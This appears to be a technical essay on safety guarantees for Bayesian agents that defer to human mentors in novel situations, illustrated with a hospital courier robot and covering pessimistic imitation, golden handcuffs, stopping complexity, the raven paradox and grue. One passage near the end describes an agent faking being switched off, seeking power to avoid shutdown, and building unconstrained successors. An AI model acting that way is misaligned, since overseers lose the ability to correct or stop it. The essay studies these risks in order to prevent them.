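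A robot that stays within 5 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within 5 nats of the courier. Staying within 5 nats of a Bayesian imitator does not guarantee this. If the courier would never use door 7, the pessimistic imitator gives that door zero probability, so a robot held to any finite limit will never use it either.

There may be no policy that satisfies the limit. In the last row of the table, every door has a probability of zero, so any choice has infinite divergence. Cohen and colleagues would let the optimiser decline to choose, and ideally a human would then choose for it. They suggest giving unfinished histories a utility of zero, so that the optimiser acts whenever its limit allows.

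### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen modify AIXI, the agent that maximises its expected reward under a universal prior. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the modified agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. The agent's value is a weighted average of its expected future rewards in which later rewards count for less. Whenever this value falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action.

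Suppose the robot assigns probability p to every future reward being −L, and otherwise expects a perfect reward of 1 forever. Its value is then 1 − (L+1)p, which reaches −1 when p is 2/(L+1). If L is a million, a chance of about two in a million is enough for a mentor to take over. The name "golden handcuffs" comes from pay that makes an employee reluctant to leave. A robot that already earns close to the highest reward it can imagine is similarly reluctant to try anything new, because it could lose far more than it could gain.

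The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, so that it can learn from its mentors. At step t it does so with probability t^(-1/3), and the mentor stays in control for a period that slowly lengthens as t grows.

### Stopping complexity

Ebtekar and Cohen measure how novel a moment is by the length of the shortest program that reads the history and halts exactly then. This length is the stopping complexity K_stop(h) of the history h up to that moment, a quantity that Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic introduced in 2017. The stopping probability M_stop(h) is the probability that a random program halts exactly at the end of h, or the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p that do so.

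A program can halt only once on a given history, so the stopping probabilities across all moments add up to less than one. Therefore, however long the robot works, fewer than a million moments can have a stopping probability of at least one in a million.

If a program can recognise an event E, the first moment E happens has a stopping complexity of at most K(E) plus a constant, because the program only has to test for E at each step and halt when E occurs. To halt at the nth occurrence, it must also count to n, which takes about K(n) more bits, so the first fire alarm is a more novel moment than the fiftieth.

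### Why the optimiser leaves new events to a mentor

Take any program for the world and pair it with a monitor, which is another program that reads the history. A short piece of code i runs both. It passes on the observations and rewards from the world program until the monitor halts, and from then on it makes every reward −L. The agent's prior includes all programs of this kind, and those whose monitors have not yet halted predict the past as well as the world programs they contain. After a history h, the agent therefore gives permanent disaster a probability of at least 2^-|i| · M_stop(h), where |i| is the length of the code. In all other cases its value is at most 1, so

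value after h ≤ 1 − (L+1) · 2^-|i| · M_stop(h).

The right-hand side is −1 or less if M_stop(h) is at least 2^(|i|+1)/(L+1). When E happens for the first time, M_stop(h) is at least 2^-K(E) divided by a constant. Collecting the constants into a single number C gives the condition

L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C).

If L satisfies it, the optimiser never triggers E before a mentor does. The argument also covers actions the agent is only considering. An action that would trigger E for the first time has a value of −1 or less, and the optimiser is in charge only if its best action has a value above −1, so it chooses something else. If E happens on its own, for example when an alarm starts to ring, a mentor chooses the response.

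A larger L also protects against repetitions of E. If L is 1,024 times the required minimum, the optimiser cannot cause any of the first 37 occurrences of E.

Unlike Cohen and Hutter's guarantee, this one holds with certainty and does not depend on the prior weight of the true world. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent's regret relative to the best mentor is of order T^(2/3+ε) after T steps, for any ε above zero. The steps from which the agent can expect noticeably less reward than the best mentor therefore become an ever smaller share of the total. This comparison excludes mentors that the agent almost never samples.

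### Missing probability as ignorance

Some hypotheses in a universal prior stop producing output, which leaves part of the probability missing. In one of their two interpretations, Wyeth and Hutter treat this gap as total ignorance. The agent's beliefs are then a set of probability distributions, one for every way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. A pessimistic agent can respond to the gap with caution by calculating its expected utility from the worst distribution in the set.

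Suppose the robot's probabilities for what happens after it opens door 7 add up to only 99.999%, all of it on a reward of 1 forever. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one gives a value of 1. Counting the missing 0.001% as zero reward gives 0.99999. Counting it as the worst possible reward, here −1,048,576, gives about −9.5, so a mentor takes over.

A default of zero can already make an agent careful. Wyeth and Hutter compare an action that earns 1 point at every step with one that earns 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction each time. If each later step counts half as much as the one before, the first action is worth 1 and the second only 2/3. But zero is a pessimistic default only when it is the lowest reward. Wyeth and Hutter cite 2016 work by Martin and colleagues, in which agents whose rewards are all negative prefer the interaction to end.

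Ebtekar and Cohen propose a version of their agent that uses this idea. All modelled rewards lie between 0 and 1, and any missing reward counts as −L, so a program that stops producing output has the same effect as one that predicts disaster. They note that the resulting value is a Choquet integral, which Wyeth and Hutter use to calculate expected utilities when probabilities are incomplete.

### What the guarantee costs

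Suppose that "door 7 opens while no alarm is ringing" takes 20 bits to describe and that C is zero. L must then be at least 2^20, or 1,048,576. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which the agent's value falls to −1 or below is at most

L/(1−γ) · ln(1/w(μ)),

where γ is the factor by which each step of delay reduces a reward. If γ is 0.99 and the true world has a prior weight of 2^-100, the limit is 1,048,576 × 100 × 69.3, or about 7.3 billion steps. A robot that makes 50 trips a day, with one step per trip, would need about 400,000 years to take that many.

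| K(E) + C | Smallest L | Chance of disaster that brings in a mentor | Limit on expected safety deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 1 in about 500 | 7.1 million |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 1 in about 500,000 | 7.3 billion |
| 30 bits | about 1 billion | 1 in about 500 million | 7.4 trillion |

The true number of deferrals may be far below the limit. But setting C to zero is optimistic, because C has to include the length of the code that runs a world and a monitor side by side, and each extra bit doubles the limit. Background knowledge of the building helps much less than a short description of the event. Cutting the description of the world from 100 bits to 50 only halves the limit, and cutting K(E) + C by a single bit does the same.

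The random handovers also take up a lot of the mentors' time. With Ebtekar and Cohen's schedule and the same γ, the robot at step one million, after 55 years of work, has a 1% chance per step of starting a period of about 230 steps under a mentor. The mentors would therefore still be making about 70% of the trips at that point, and about 26% at step one billion.

The regret guarantee also becomes informative very late, because its constants grow with L². With these numbers and a single mentor, the bound is consistent with the largest possible shortfall at every step for about the first 3 × 10^43 steps. A schedule that hands over less often, or a sharper proof, might improve these figures a great deal. As they stand, the theorems show that safety from simple new events is compatible with eventually matching the best mentor, but they don't show that the method would be practical for a hospital.

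### The unknown weight of the truth

The designers must choose α or β without knowing the prior weight of the truth. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they have no general guidance on estimating it. Ebtekar and Cohen avoid the problem in their safety theorem, but the limits on deferrals and regret still depend on it. All three designs also assume that the truth is among the hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often unrealistic, but think it plausible that a close enough approximation would do.

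Cohen and Hutter's theorem shows how large the problem is. If the switch to zero reward takes 20 bits to specify and the true world has a weight of 2^-100, being 99% sure that the agent respects a precedent requires a β within about 10^-38 of one. Both papers that rely on this weight suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions for a while first, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If the true world has reached a weight of one half by then, a β within five billionths of one is enough.

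However, an apprenticeship without alarms can't raise the weight of the right rule for alarms. Suppose that the courier's true policy is "doors 1 to 4 until an alarm rings, and then door 7", which takes 30 more bits to describe than the plain four-door rule. After any number of ordinary trips, the plain rule still has about a billion times the weight of the true policy. A designer who sees how well the plain rule fits might conclude that the truth has a weight near one and set α to one in a thousand. The top set would then exclude the true policy, and the robot might walk through door 2 during the fire without asking. To be 99% sure of keeping the true policy, the designer would have to set α below about one in 100 billion.

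### Agents that no computer can run

With a full universal prior, all three agents are incomputable. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda note that their imitator becomes computable if it considers only programs that finish within a fixed multiple of the length of their input. Cohen and Hutter likewise limit the time and memory of the world-models and give an algorithm that approximates their agent. Ebtekar and Cohen say that the result is still very slow. They hope that large neural networks already approximate Solomonoff's method, in which case engineers might adapt existing training techniques. They cite 2025 work on training a network to give pessimistic estimates of reward.

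Approximation is more dangerous for these agents than for ordinary predictors. A weather forecaster loses little by ignoring every hypothesis with a weight below one in a million, but a pessimistic agent that does so may ignore the hypotheses that would have made it stop. Cohen and colleagues consider replacing the top set with an ensemble of separately trained models. Where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to recommend this without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. Ten models trained on the courier's log could all predict door 3 during a fire even if the log records no fire.

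### Mentors and new situations

The theorems cover an agent that defers to its mentor in new situations, but they don't show that the mentor handles those situations well. The courier may never have been in a fire either. If the courier panics and carries the samples through the isolation ward, that event then has a precedent. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their guarantee depends on mentors who never cause the bad event, and say that researchers must study how feasible this is. They add that a mentor inherits the situation that earlier decisions created. A courier who takes over in a smoke-filled basement may have no safe door left, even if the courier would never have chosen to go down there.

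In the hospital, deferral is therefore most useful when someone present knows things the log leaves out. A courier, for example, can read the emergency signs or phone the fire brigade. Deferral helps much less when the situation is equally new to everyone.

The agents also avoid new events that are harmless or good. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their agent could not achieve a result beyond its mentors' abilities if a short program can recognise that result. Some interruptions would also be pointless. A very short program can halt at trip number 2^20, so with a large enough L the robot would call the courier on its 1,048,576th trip only because the number is round. More adventurous mentors would give the agent more options, and Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish a program's properties, might show that such mentors are safe.

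The agent might also resist the handover. Ebtekar and Cohen compare their design with an agent that has an off switch and plans as if the switch did nothing. Such an agent has no reason to protect the switch, but it may learn that people expect the switch to work and will scrap the agent if it keeps running after they press it. It might then pretend to be off whenever someone presses the switch. Pretending could reduce its reward, so it might try to persuade people or gain power so that it doesn't have to pretend. Ebtekar and Cohen's own optimiser also plans as if no mentor would ever take over, but they expect it to be more robust because the trigger is inside the agent, so a mentor can step in and shut it down when something unexpected happens.

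They have no solution for successors. The agent might build another agent without the same constraints, and a mentor who then takes over the original may be unable to stop the new one. The safety theorem would rule this out if no mentor had ever built a successor and a short program could recognise the act. But an agent can start another program in many ways, so a description that covers all of them could be long, and each additional bit doubles the L that the hospital needs.

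### Other rules for asking

Many recent methods for deferring to people instead learn how often the machine and the human expert succeed, and hand over where the human does better. Ebtekar and Cohen discuss this research on learning to defer, which Rayan and Tewari, among others, extended in 2025 to decisions made in sequence. The approach works well for deciding whether the robot or the courier should handle the busy ward on Monday mornings, because both have made the trip many times, but neither has a success rate for a first fire. The robot can still hand over because the situation is new, but that doesn't show whether the courier will do any better.

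Other recent methods combine caution about dangers with optimism about opportunities, so that an agent can explore more freely. According to Ebtekar and Cohen, telling dangers from opportunities in an unknown environment takes additional assumptions about that environment. Their agent needs no such assumptions, but it treats a shortcut and a trap the same way until a mentor has tried them.

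## How fast confidence in an exceptionless rule grows

If the courier only ever uses doors 1 to 4, an agent with a universal prior becomes certain of this in the limit. Hutter counts this as a success of the theory. Cohen and colleagues worry that an optimiser can exploit the doubt that remains at any finite point. How much this doubt matters to a hospital depends on how fast it shrinks, which depends on how long the rule has to hold. From the same log, the agent can be almost sure that the rule will hold tomorrow but much less sure that it will always hold.

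Leike and Hutter work out the rates for sequences that a program can compute. So suppose the courier always uses doors 1, 2, 3 and 4 in rotation, and let p be the shortest program that prints this sequence.

### A departure on one particular trip

Suppose that the first t − 1 trips followed the rotation. Take any program that prints this log, and put in front of it the shortest program for the number t and an instruction: run the rest until it has printed t − 1 doors, then print door 7. The new program is K(t) + c bits longer than the old one, where c is the length of the instruction. The same step works for every program behind the log, so Hutter concludes that

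M(door 7 on trip t, given the log) ≥ 2^-(K(t)+c).

The probability can't be much higher than this either. The first departure from the rotation can happen on only one trip, so its probabilities for trips 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to at most one. A program that contains p can approximate all of them from below. By a standard theorem on Kolmogorov complexity, no such list of probabilities exceeds 2^-K(t) by more than a constant factor. The chance of a departure on trip t is therefore of order 2^-K(t).

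The constant factor can be enormous. Hutter's upper limit is about 2^(2|p| − K(t)), so if p has 200 bits, the limit is above one, and therefore uninformative, until K(t) exceeds 400 bits. No trip number in the robot's working life has a complexity near that. The limit on the total error, about 139 for a 200-bit source, is much more useful over a working life of ordinary length.

### Magic numbers

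Most numbers have no description much shorter than their binary digits, so 2^-K(t) is at most 1/t for most t. The agent's doubt about the next trip therefore usually falls about as fast as under Laplace's rule. Under the prior that puts half its weight on "always" and spreads the rest evenly, the doubt was 1/(n+2)². It falls more slowly under the universal prior because that prior has at least one hypothesis about every date, while the other has none.

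Some trips are exceptions to this pattern because their numbers have short descriptions. A typical number near a million takes about 29 bits in a standard code that marks its own end. The number 2^20, or 1,048,576, takes only about 14 bits, with nine for the exponent and five for "two to the power of". This 15-bit difference makes a departure on trip 1,048,576 about 33,000 times as probable as one on a typical trip with a number of similar size, again up to a constant factor. At 50 trips a day, the robot would take about 57 years to reach that trip, but if it takes over after trip 1,000, it will reach trip 1,024, or 2^10, on its first day.

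Hutter calls these "magic numbers" and grants that the extra caution looks odd, but argues that it is not completely absurd. Programmers expected trouble on 1 January 2000, and the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. Nothing happens on most simple dates, but the limit on total error keeps the agent's doubt from jumping too high too often. He adds that observers often don't know where a sequence began, and that averaging over the possible starting points smooths out the jumps. The courier may have worked for years before the log started, in which case trip 1,024 of the log has no special place in the hospital's history, but an agent that only counts log entries will still be wary of it.

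### Doubt about all later trips together

The claim "always" fails if any later trip breaks the rule, so the doubt about it includes the chance of a violation on every trip still to come. Leike and Hutter get a lower limit on this doubt from the later trip whose number is simplest to describe. Let n be the number from t onwards with the smallest K(n), so K(n) = m(t). The program "follow the rotation until trip n, then use door 7" fits the log of t trips and is about m(t) bits longer than p. The doubt is therefore at least of order 2^-m(t). Since m(t) grows more slowly than any unbounded computable function, the doubt shrinks more slowly than any computable rate.

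The next table illustrates the difference, using log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n bits as a simple substitute for K(n). The chance of a violation on trip n is then 1/(n · (log2 n)²). The table leaves out the constant c, and each bit of c would halve every probability in it.

| Trips recorded | Violation on the next trip | Within a day (50 trips) | Within a year (18,250 trips) | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
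| 1,000 | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 14 |
| 1 million | 1 in 400 million | 1 in 7.9 million | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 29 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 890 billion | 1 in 18 billion | 1 in 49 million | 1 in 43 |

Making the record a million times as long reduces the doubt that the rule will hold next year by a factor of about a million, but reduces the doubt that it will always hold by a factor of only three. With the real K, the values in the last column would eventually fall even more slowly, because some enormous numbers have far shorter descriptions than those used in this substitute.

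This is consistent with the result that the agent becomes certain in the limit. The weights 2^-K(n) of all numbers n add up to at most one, because no number's shortest program is the beginning of another's, so a random string of bits can begin with only one of them. The chances of a departure, summed over all dates, are therefore finite, which fits the finite total of errors. As t grows, the part of the sum from dates after t shrinks to zero. But very late dates can hold a large share of the total, and a date like 10^100 keeps its share until it has passed.

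Doubt about "always" shrinks so slowly that no program can compute, for every k, a number of courier trips N(k) after which the doubt is below 2^-k. If one could, the lower limit on the doubt would require m(N(k)) to be at least k minus a constant. But the program and k together would describe N(k) in only about 2 log2 k bits plus a constant, which is too few for large k. Some number of trips is enough for any single level of confidence, such as 99%, but a hospital that wants to trust the rule for ever has no method for working out this number in advance for every level.

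### Hempel's ravens and Nicod's criterion

So far the doubt has generally fallen. One might also expect every trip through a permitted door to reduce it a little. The philosopher Jean Nicod proposed a principle of this kind, now called Nicod's criterion, under which seeing an F that is a G raises our belief that all Fs are Gs. For example, seeing a black raven supports "all ravens are black".

In 1945, Carl Hempel showed that Nicod's criterion has a strange consequence, which is that a green apple can be evidence that all ravens are black. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A green apple is neither black nor a raven, so by Nicod's criterion it supports the second statement. If equivalent statements have the same evidence, which philosophers call the equivalence condition, the apple also supports the first, and one could gather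 evidence about ravens without observing any.

The usual Bayesian reply, which I. J. Good gave in 1960, is that the apple is evidence, but extremely weak evidence, because there are vastly more non-black things than ravens. Leike and Hutter point out that this depends on the prior belief that a random object is about equally likely to be black whether or not all ravens are.

One treatment of the raven paradox keeps the equivalence condition and gives up Nicod's criterion. It represents each observation as one of four symbols, for a black raven, a non-black raven, a black non-raven and a non-black non-raven. The rule "all ravens are black" holds for every sequence that never contains the symbol for a non-black raven. The rule "all non-black things are non-ravens" holds for the same sequences, so the equivalence condition is met automatically. Rathmanner and Hutter use the same four symbols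 and note that the universal prior implicitly favours such rules, because each sets the frequency of a symbol to exactly zero, which is a simple number.

### How a black raven can count against the rule

Leike and Hutter sort the programs that fit the record so far into five groups by how they continue. Each letter in the table stands for the total weight of one group just before the next observation.

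| Group | What the programs print next | Do they ever break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Something other than the actual observation | No |
| B | Something other than the actual observation | Yes |
| C | The actual observation | No |
| D | The actual observation | Yes, later |
| E | Nothing | No |

Before the observation, the weight in favour of the rule is A + C + E and the weight against it is B + D. Afterwards only C and D remain. The observation raises the belief in the rule if the odds C/D are higher than the odds (A + C + E)/(B + D). Multiplying out and cancelling CD gives the condition

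BC > AD + DE.

If the inequality is reversed, an observation that obeys the rule lowers belief in it. The observation rules out some possibilities in which the rule holds (A and E) and some in which it fails (B), and belief falls when it rules out a larger share of the former.

Leike and Hutter's example starts from a prior with three main hypotheses. It gives a weight of 1/2 to "only non-black non-ravens, for ever" and 1/4 to "only black ravens, for ever". It gives 1/4 − ε to "one black raven, then only non-black ravens". The remaining ε goes to the ordinary universal prior, so the mixture is itself a universal prior for some universal machine. The belief in the rule starts at 75% or more. If the first observation is a black raven, it excludes the hypothesis with no ravens, which was the main reason to believe the rule. The belief is then at most

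(1/4 + ε)/(1/2 − ε).

With ε = 0.01 this is 0.26/0.49, or about 53%.

The same can happen with a constraint for emergencies, such as "the courier never uses door 2 while an alarm is ringing". Suppose that the agent gives half of its prior to "no alarm ever rings", which makes the rule true because there is never an occasion to break it. If the rest of the prior is divided as in the example with ravens, the agent's confidence in the rule drops from 75% to 53% after the first alarm, even though the courier obeys the rule by avoiding door 2. Before the alarm, a high probability for this rule would not have been a good reason to trust it in a fire.

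### Infinitely many drops, or finitely many

The effect also occurs without the specially built prior used in this example. Leike and Hutter prove that under the unnormalised prior M, belief in the rule falls infinitely often along every computable sequence that obeys it, including the sequence of only black ravens. This holds for every universal machine.

The programs in group E, which stop printing, can lower the agent's confidence in the rule. Under M, a record that stops counts as one that kept the rule, so the agent loses some support for the rule whenever the record continues. This effect is usually small compared with the others, but Leike and Hutter construct programs that make it large enough to outweigh them at certain trips. Such a program contains a number n and prints the log up to trip n. Before printing each later trip, it searches for a description of the trip's number that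 is shorter than the number's logarithm, and it prints the trip only if it finds one. It eventually reaches a number t, no larger than about 4n, that has no such description, so it searches forever and prints nothing more.

The program stops at t without containing t, so it can be short even though t has no short description. A program that departs from the rotation on trip t must specify t, so groups A and B have very little weight. For suitable choices of n, the product DE is then larger than BC, and the next ordinary trip lowers the belief in the rule. These drops are tiny because D and E both shrink towards zero, and the belief still approaches one.

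Normalising M so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols always add up to one removes group E. The belief then falls only if AD is greater than BC, that is, if D/C is greater than B/A. For a computable sequence, A and B are both of order 2^-K(t), so B/A never falls below some fixed positive number. D/C tends to zero as the agent learns the sequence, so after finitely many trips, every further trip raises the belief in the rule.

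Neither result applies to a courier who picks among the permitted doors at random. Leike and Hutter consider observations drawn evenly from the three kinds that obey the rule, and find that AD, BC and DE all shrink at the same rate. Whether a given observation raises or lowers belief in the rule then depends on the universal machine and on chance.

### A surprise that breaks no rule

Confidence in the rule can drop more when the courier's routine changes. Suppose that after a million trips in strict rotation, the courier uses door 3 when door 2 was due. Door 3 is permitted, so the rule still holds. But the agent's confidence in the rule came largely from its confidence in the rotation, which this trip broke.

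The programs that now fit the log all follow the rotation for exactly t trips and then do something else. Some keep to the permitted doors afterwards, and others use door 7 on the next trip. Both kinds need about K(t) bits to specify when the change happens, so the long record before the change is little evidence for one kind over the other. Leike and Hutter's proof implies that after a surprise like this, the agent's belief in the rule is at most 1 − 2^-b, where b is a constant that does not depend on t. If b were 7, the agent could be at most about 99.2% sure, even if it had been 99.9999% sure the day before.

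Normalisation does not remove this effect. Leike and Hutter use it to construct an incomputable sequence on which the normalised prior's belief in the rule falls infinitely often. Each time the belief recovers, they insert another surprising observation that the rule permits. For the hospital, this means a 99.9999% probability that the courier will keep to the rule all year may rest mostly on the courier's routine. A new shift pattern could remove much of that confidence even if the courier never breaks the rule.

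### Should Nicod's criterion go?

Leike and Hutter conclude that Nicod's criterion is at fault, not Solomonoff's method, and Leike repeats this conclusion in his thesis. They support it with a case Good published in 1967 that doesn't involve universal priors. One world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world. If the two worlds are equally probable at first, drawing a black raven lowers the probability that all ravens are black from 50% to about 9%. They also imagine a friend who collects atypical objects. A black raven in her collection would hardly make anyone more confident that all ravens are black.

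Nicod's criterion still has supporters, among whom Leike and Hutter name J. L. Mackie, Hempel and Patrick Maher. A defender can object that both cases rely on background knowledge, about the numbers of birds or about the friend's taste, and that the criterion was only plausible for someone who has none. The universal prior models such a person fairly well, and its normalised version violates the criterion only finitely many times on any computable sequence.

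A defender could also restrict the criterion to records that contain only ravens. These records need just two symbols, one for black ravens and one for non-black ravens. Group A is then empty, because the only alternative to a black raven breaks the rule. If the prior is also normalised, E is zero, the condition becomes BC > 0, and every black raven raises the belief. The corresponding log would record only whether each trip used one of doors 1 to 4. With a more informative log that shows which door the courier used, permitted trips can lower the agent's confidence.

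This restricted criterion seems defensible, and it avoids Hempel's paradox because it doesn't cover apples. Good's example is enough to reject the general criterion, because a principle about evidence is of little use if it fails whenever we know something relevant.

The strange result about apples remains even if we give up the general criterion. Leike and Hutter's theorem about the normalised prior covers every computable sequence without a non-black raven, including one that consists only of green apples. From some point on, each further apple raises the belief that all ravens are black. In the same way, if the courier's routine is computable, each trip without an alarm eventually raises the agent's belief that the courier never uses door 2 during an alarm, because it excludes the programs in which an alarm and a violation occur on that trip. But such a trip does not change the odds between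 two hypotheses that differ only in what the courier does during an alarm.

### Trust for a limited time

For limited periods there are guarantees that someone could actually calculate. Ebtekar and Cohen, who credit Cohen and Hutter with explaining how slowly confidence in "all future rewards will be non-negative" can grow, point out that confidence about the near future typically becomes high much earlier. Their lemma concerns an event that never happens under the true source, such as a violation of a rule that the courier always obeys. After each trip, the agent gives some probability to a violation exactly s trips later. If the true source has prior weight w, the expected sum of these probabilities over the whole future is at most

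s · ln(1/w).

The proof is easiest to follow for forecasts one day ahead, with s = 50. Suppose the agent forecasts once each morning and gives a violation that day a probability of α. A second predictor makes the same predictions but assumes that no violation will occur. On each day without a violation, its loss is lower than the agent's by ln(1/(1−α)), which is at least α. By dominance, the agent's expected total loss exceeds the true source's by at most ln(1/w), and no predictor has a lower expected loss than the true source. The expected sum of α over all mornings is therefore at most ln(1/w). An agent that makes a new forecast after every trip produces 50 such series, each starting at a different time of day, so the expected sum over all its forecasts is at most 50 ln(1/w).

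Ebtekar and Cohen note that the lemma extends to any event that never happens under the true source. One such event is "there was a violation in the last 50 trips", so the same limit covers a violation at any time in the next 50 trips, not only on the fiftieth. If the record ends, they count that as a violation, whereas Leike and Hutter count it as keeping the rule, so the limit holds even by the stricter standard.

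If the source takes 300 bits, ln(1/w) is about 208, and the total expected doubt about the next day is at most 10,400. The expected number of trips after which the agent gives a violation within the next day a probability above 1% is therefore at most 1.04 million, or 57 years of work. For a violation within the next year, the limit is 380 million trips, or about 21,000 years. These are worst cases, and the illustrative figures for the rotation were far lower. Background knowledge lowers the limits in proportion to the bits it removes, so if the fire regulations reduce the unknown part of the source from 300 bits to 30, the limit for the next day falls to less than six years. Even then, the lemma limits how many trips can leave the agent in serious doubt about the next day, but not when they occur, so some could come late.

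The limit grows with s, so it gives no information about "always". Cohen and Hutter's k-step variation distance is the total variation distance restricted to events that the next k symbols decide. It can cover "no violation this year", which depends on a fixed number of trips, but not "always", which depends on all of them. Cohen and Hutter prove that all the hypotheses their pessimistic agent considers when looking for the worst case approach the truth even in total variation distance, but this result is asymptotic and gives no rate.

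Ebtekar and Cohen's agent can choose its actions without the probability that a rule will always hold, because it gives later rewards less weight. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%, a reward 500 steps ahead counts for less than a hundredth of an immediate one, so doubts about the distant future barely affect the agent's choices. A hospital could similarly renew the robot's permission every morning and rely only on the probability that the rule will hold that day. The hospital would need the probability that the rule will always hold for a decision it cannot reverse, such as bricking up door 7 because the courier never used it.

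## Rules that fit the record and then change

Suppose the courier's rule was "avoid door 7 until trip 2,000" rather than "avoid door 7". The log ends at trip 1,000, so it fits both rules, and the robot will reach trip 2,000 after 20 days at work. Almost everyone would bet on the plain rule, but philosophers have long disagreed about what justifies such bets. The universal prior gives more weight to the plain rule because its program is shorter, but a program's length depends on the machine that runs it.

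### Grue emeralds and shunned doors

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If these emeralds support the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, they seem to support equally well the prediction that those emeralds will be grue, and therefore blue.

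Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with. He was answering the objection that "grue" mentions a date and "green" does not. Call an object bleen if someone examines it before the date and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

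The same kind of redefinition works for doors. Let "shun" mean to avoid a door before trip 2,000 and use it from then on, and let "seek" mean to use a door before trip 2,000 and avoid it from then on. In these terms, "the courier shuns door 7" is the short rule, while "the courier avoids door 7" becomes "the courier shuns door 7 until trip 2,000 and seeks it afterwards".

Goodman's own solution was to trust words that people have often used in successful predictions. "Green" has a long history of this kind and "grue" has none. A robot that has only the courier's log has no such history to consult.

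Saul Kripke raised a different problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined "quus" as an operation that gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If someone has never added numbers as large as 57, all their past answers fit both operations. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that this person used the word "plus" to mean plus and not quus.

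Goodman's problem is about what to predict, while Kripke's is about whether there is any fact about which rule the courier was following. The courier has stopped work and will never make trip 2,000, so no later trip can show which rule it was. If the courier tells the manager "I never use door 7", the sceptic can ask whether "never" meant "never before trip 2,000". Kripke rejected the reply that the simpler rule is more likely, because simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact but can't supply the fact. His own answer was that a rule gets its content from other people's practice of correction, so here it would come from the hospital's staff, who would correct a colleague who started to use door 7 on trip 2,000.

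A robot has to solve Goodman's problem to predict what the courier will do, and Kripke's as well if it has to learn what the courier was forbidden to do. Kripke's problem poses the same difficulty as the planner-reward pairs, which all fit the courier's complete behaviour. Records of staff correcting each other would help with both problems, because they provide evidence about the rule that the courier's trips don't.

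### What the trigger costs

The number 2,000 takes about 18 bits in the simple code used earlier to estimate K(n). If the instruction to change doors takes another 12, the switching rule takes 230 bits, compared with 200 for the plain rule. As with the rule that lapses when an alarm rings, the odds in favour of the plain rule stay at about a billion to one throughout the log.

This answers Goodman only if the programming language has no short word for "shun". The invariance theorem limits how much the language can matter. An interpreter is a program that lets one machine run another machine's programs. If machine U needs an interpreter of c bits to run the programs of machine V, then

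K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x,

because one can always put the interpreter in front of V's shortest program. A similar inequality holds in the other direction. The gap in length between two rules can therefore change, from one machine to the other, by at most the combined length of the two interpreters.

The plain rule is guaranteed to keep its 30-bit lead only if the two interpreters together take less than 30 bits, and few pairs are that short. Chater and Vitányi estimated a difference of a few hundred bits for common grammar formalisms.

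Sterkenburg points out that the theorem offers less protection than it seems to. If we fix two machines and study longer and longer sequences, the complexity per symbol becomes the same on both. But if we fix a sequence and then choose the machines, the two complexities can differ by as much as we like. The hospital has one log of fixed length, so the second case applies. Even for a longer log, complexity per symbol would be the wrong measure, because 30 bits is only 0.03 bits per trip over 1,000 trips, yet those 30 bits determine what the robot expects on trip 2,000.

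### Two machines that disagree about trip 2,000

Let U be the machine on which the plain rule takes 200 bits and the switching rule takes 230. We can build another universal machine, W, on which the switching rule is shorter. W first reads bits until it reaches a 0 or has read ten 1s. After ten 1s, it runs the rest of the program exactly as U would. After a 0, it does the same, except that it replaces every door from trip 2,000 onwards with door 7. W is universal because it can run any of U's programs with ten 1s added to the front.

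On W, the shortest program for the switching rule is a 0 followed by U's program for the plain rule.

| | Machine U | Machine W |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the plain rule | 200 bits | 210 bits |
| Length of the switching rule | 230 bits | 201 bits |
| Probability of door 7 on trip 2,000, given the log | about 1 in a billion | about 99.9% |
| Limit on total excess loss if the courier follows the plain rule | 200 bits | 210 bits |

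The log favours neither machine, because their predictions are identical up to trip 1,999. If the courier were still at work and used door 3 on trip 2,000, an imitator based on W would lose ten bits more on that trip than one based on U. The two would agree again on every later trip. The guarantee about total loss is therefore almost as good for W as for U, though W's imitator makes a confident mistake on the one trip where the machines differ.

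The mistake could be permanent for the robot because it has replaced the courier, so nobody else chooses a door on trip 2,000. A robot that samples its actions from W's predictions would almost certainly open door 7. If it added its own trips to the record, it would count trip 2,000 as evidence that the courier's rule had changed.

Hutter's remedy for short records is to add background knowledge. This works against a machine whose only quirk is a short code for one odd rule about the courier. If the record also includes a library of medical textbooks, that code no longer fits, because it doesn't print them. But W passes on the output of every program unchanged until trip 2,000, so it can reproduce the library exactly as well as U can.

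W looks rigged because its design mentions trip 2,000 and door 7. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider allowing only machines that have short interpreters for each other, but they object that this only moves the problem to the choice of a reference machine. They also describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to do without a reference machine by weighting all universal machines according to how easily they simulate one another. Müller found that no stable set of weights exists.

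A limit on interpreter length would also have to be very strict. W needs a ten-bit interpreter to run U's programs, and U might need a 40-bit one to run W's. A limit low enough to exclude W would probably exclude most pairs of ordinary programming languages.

### An agent that never tests its fears

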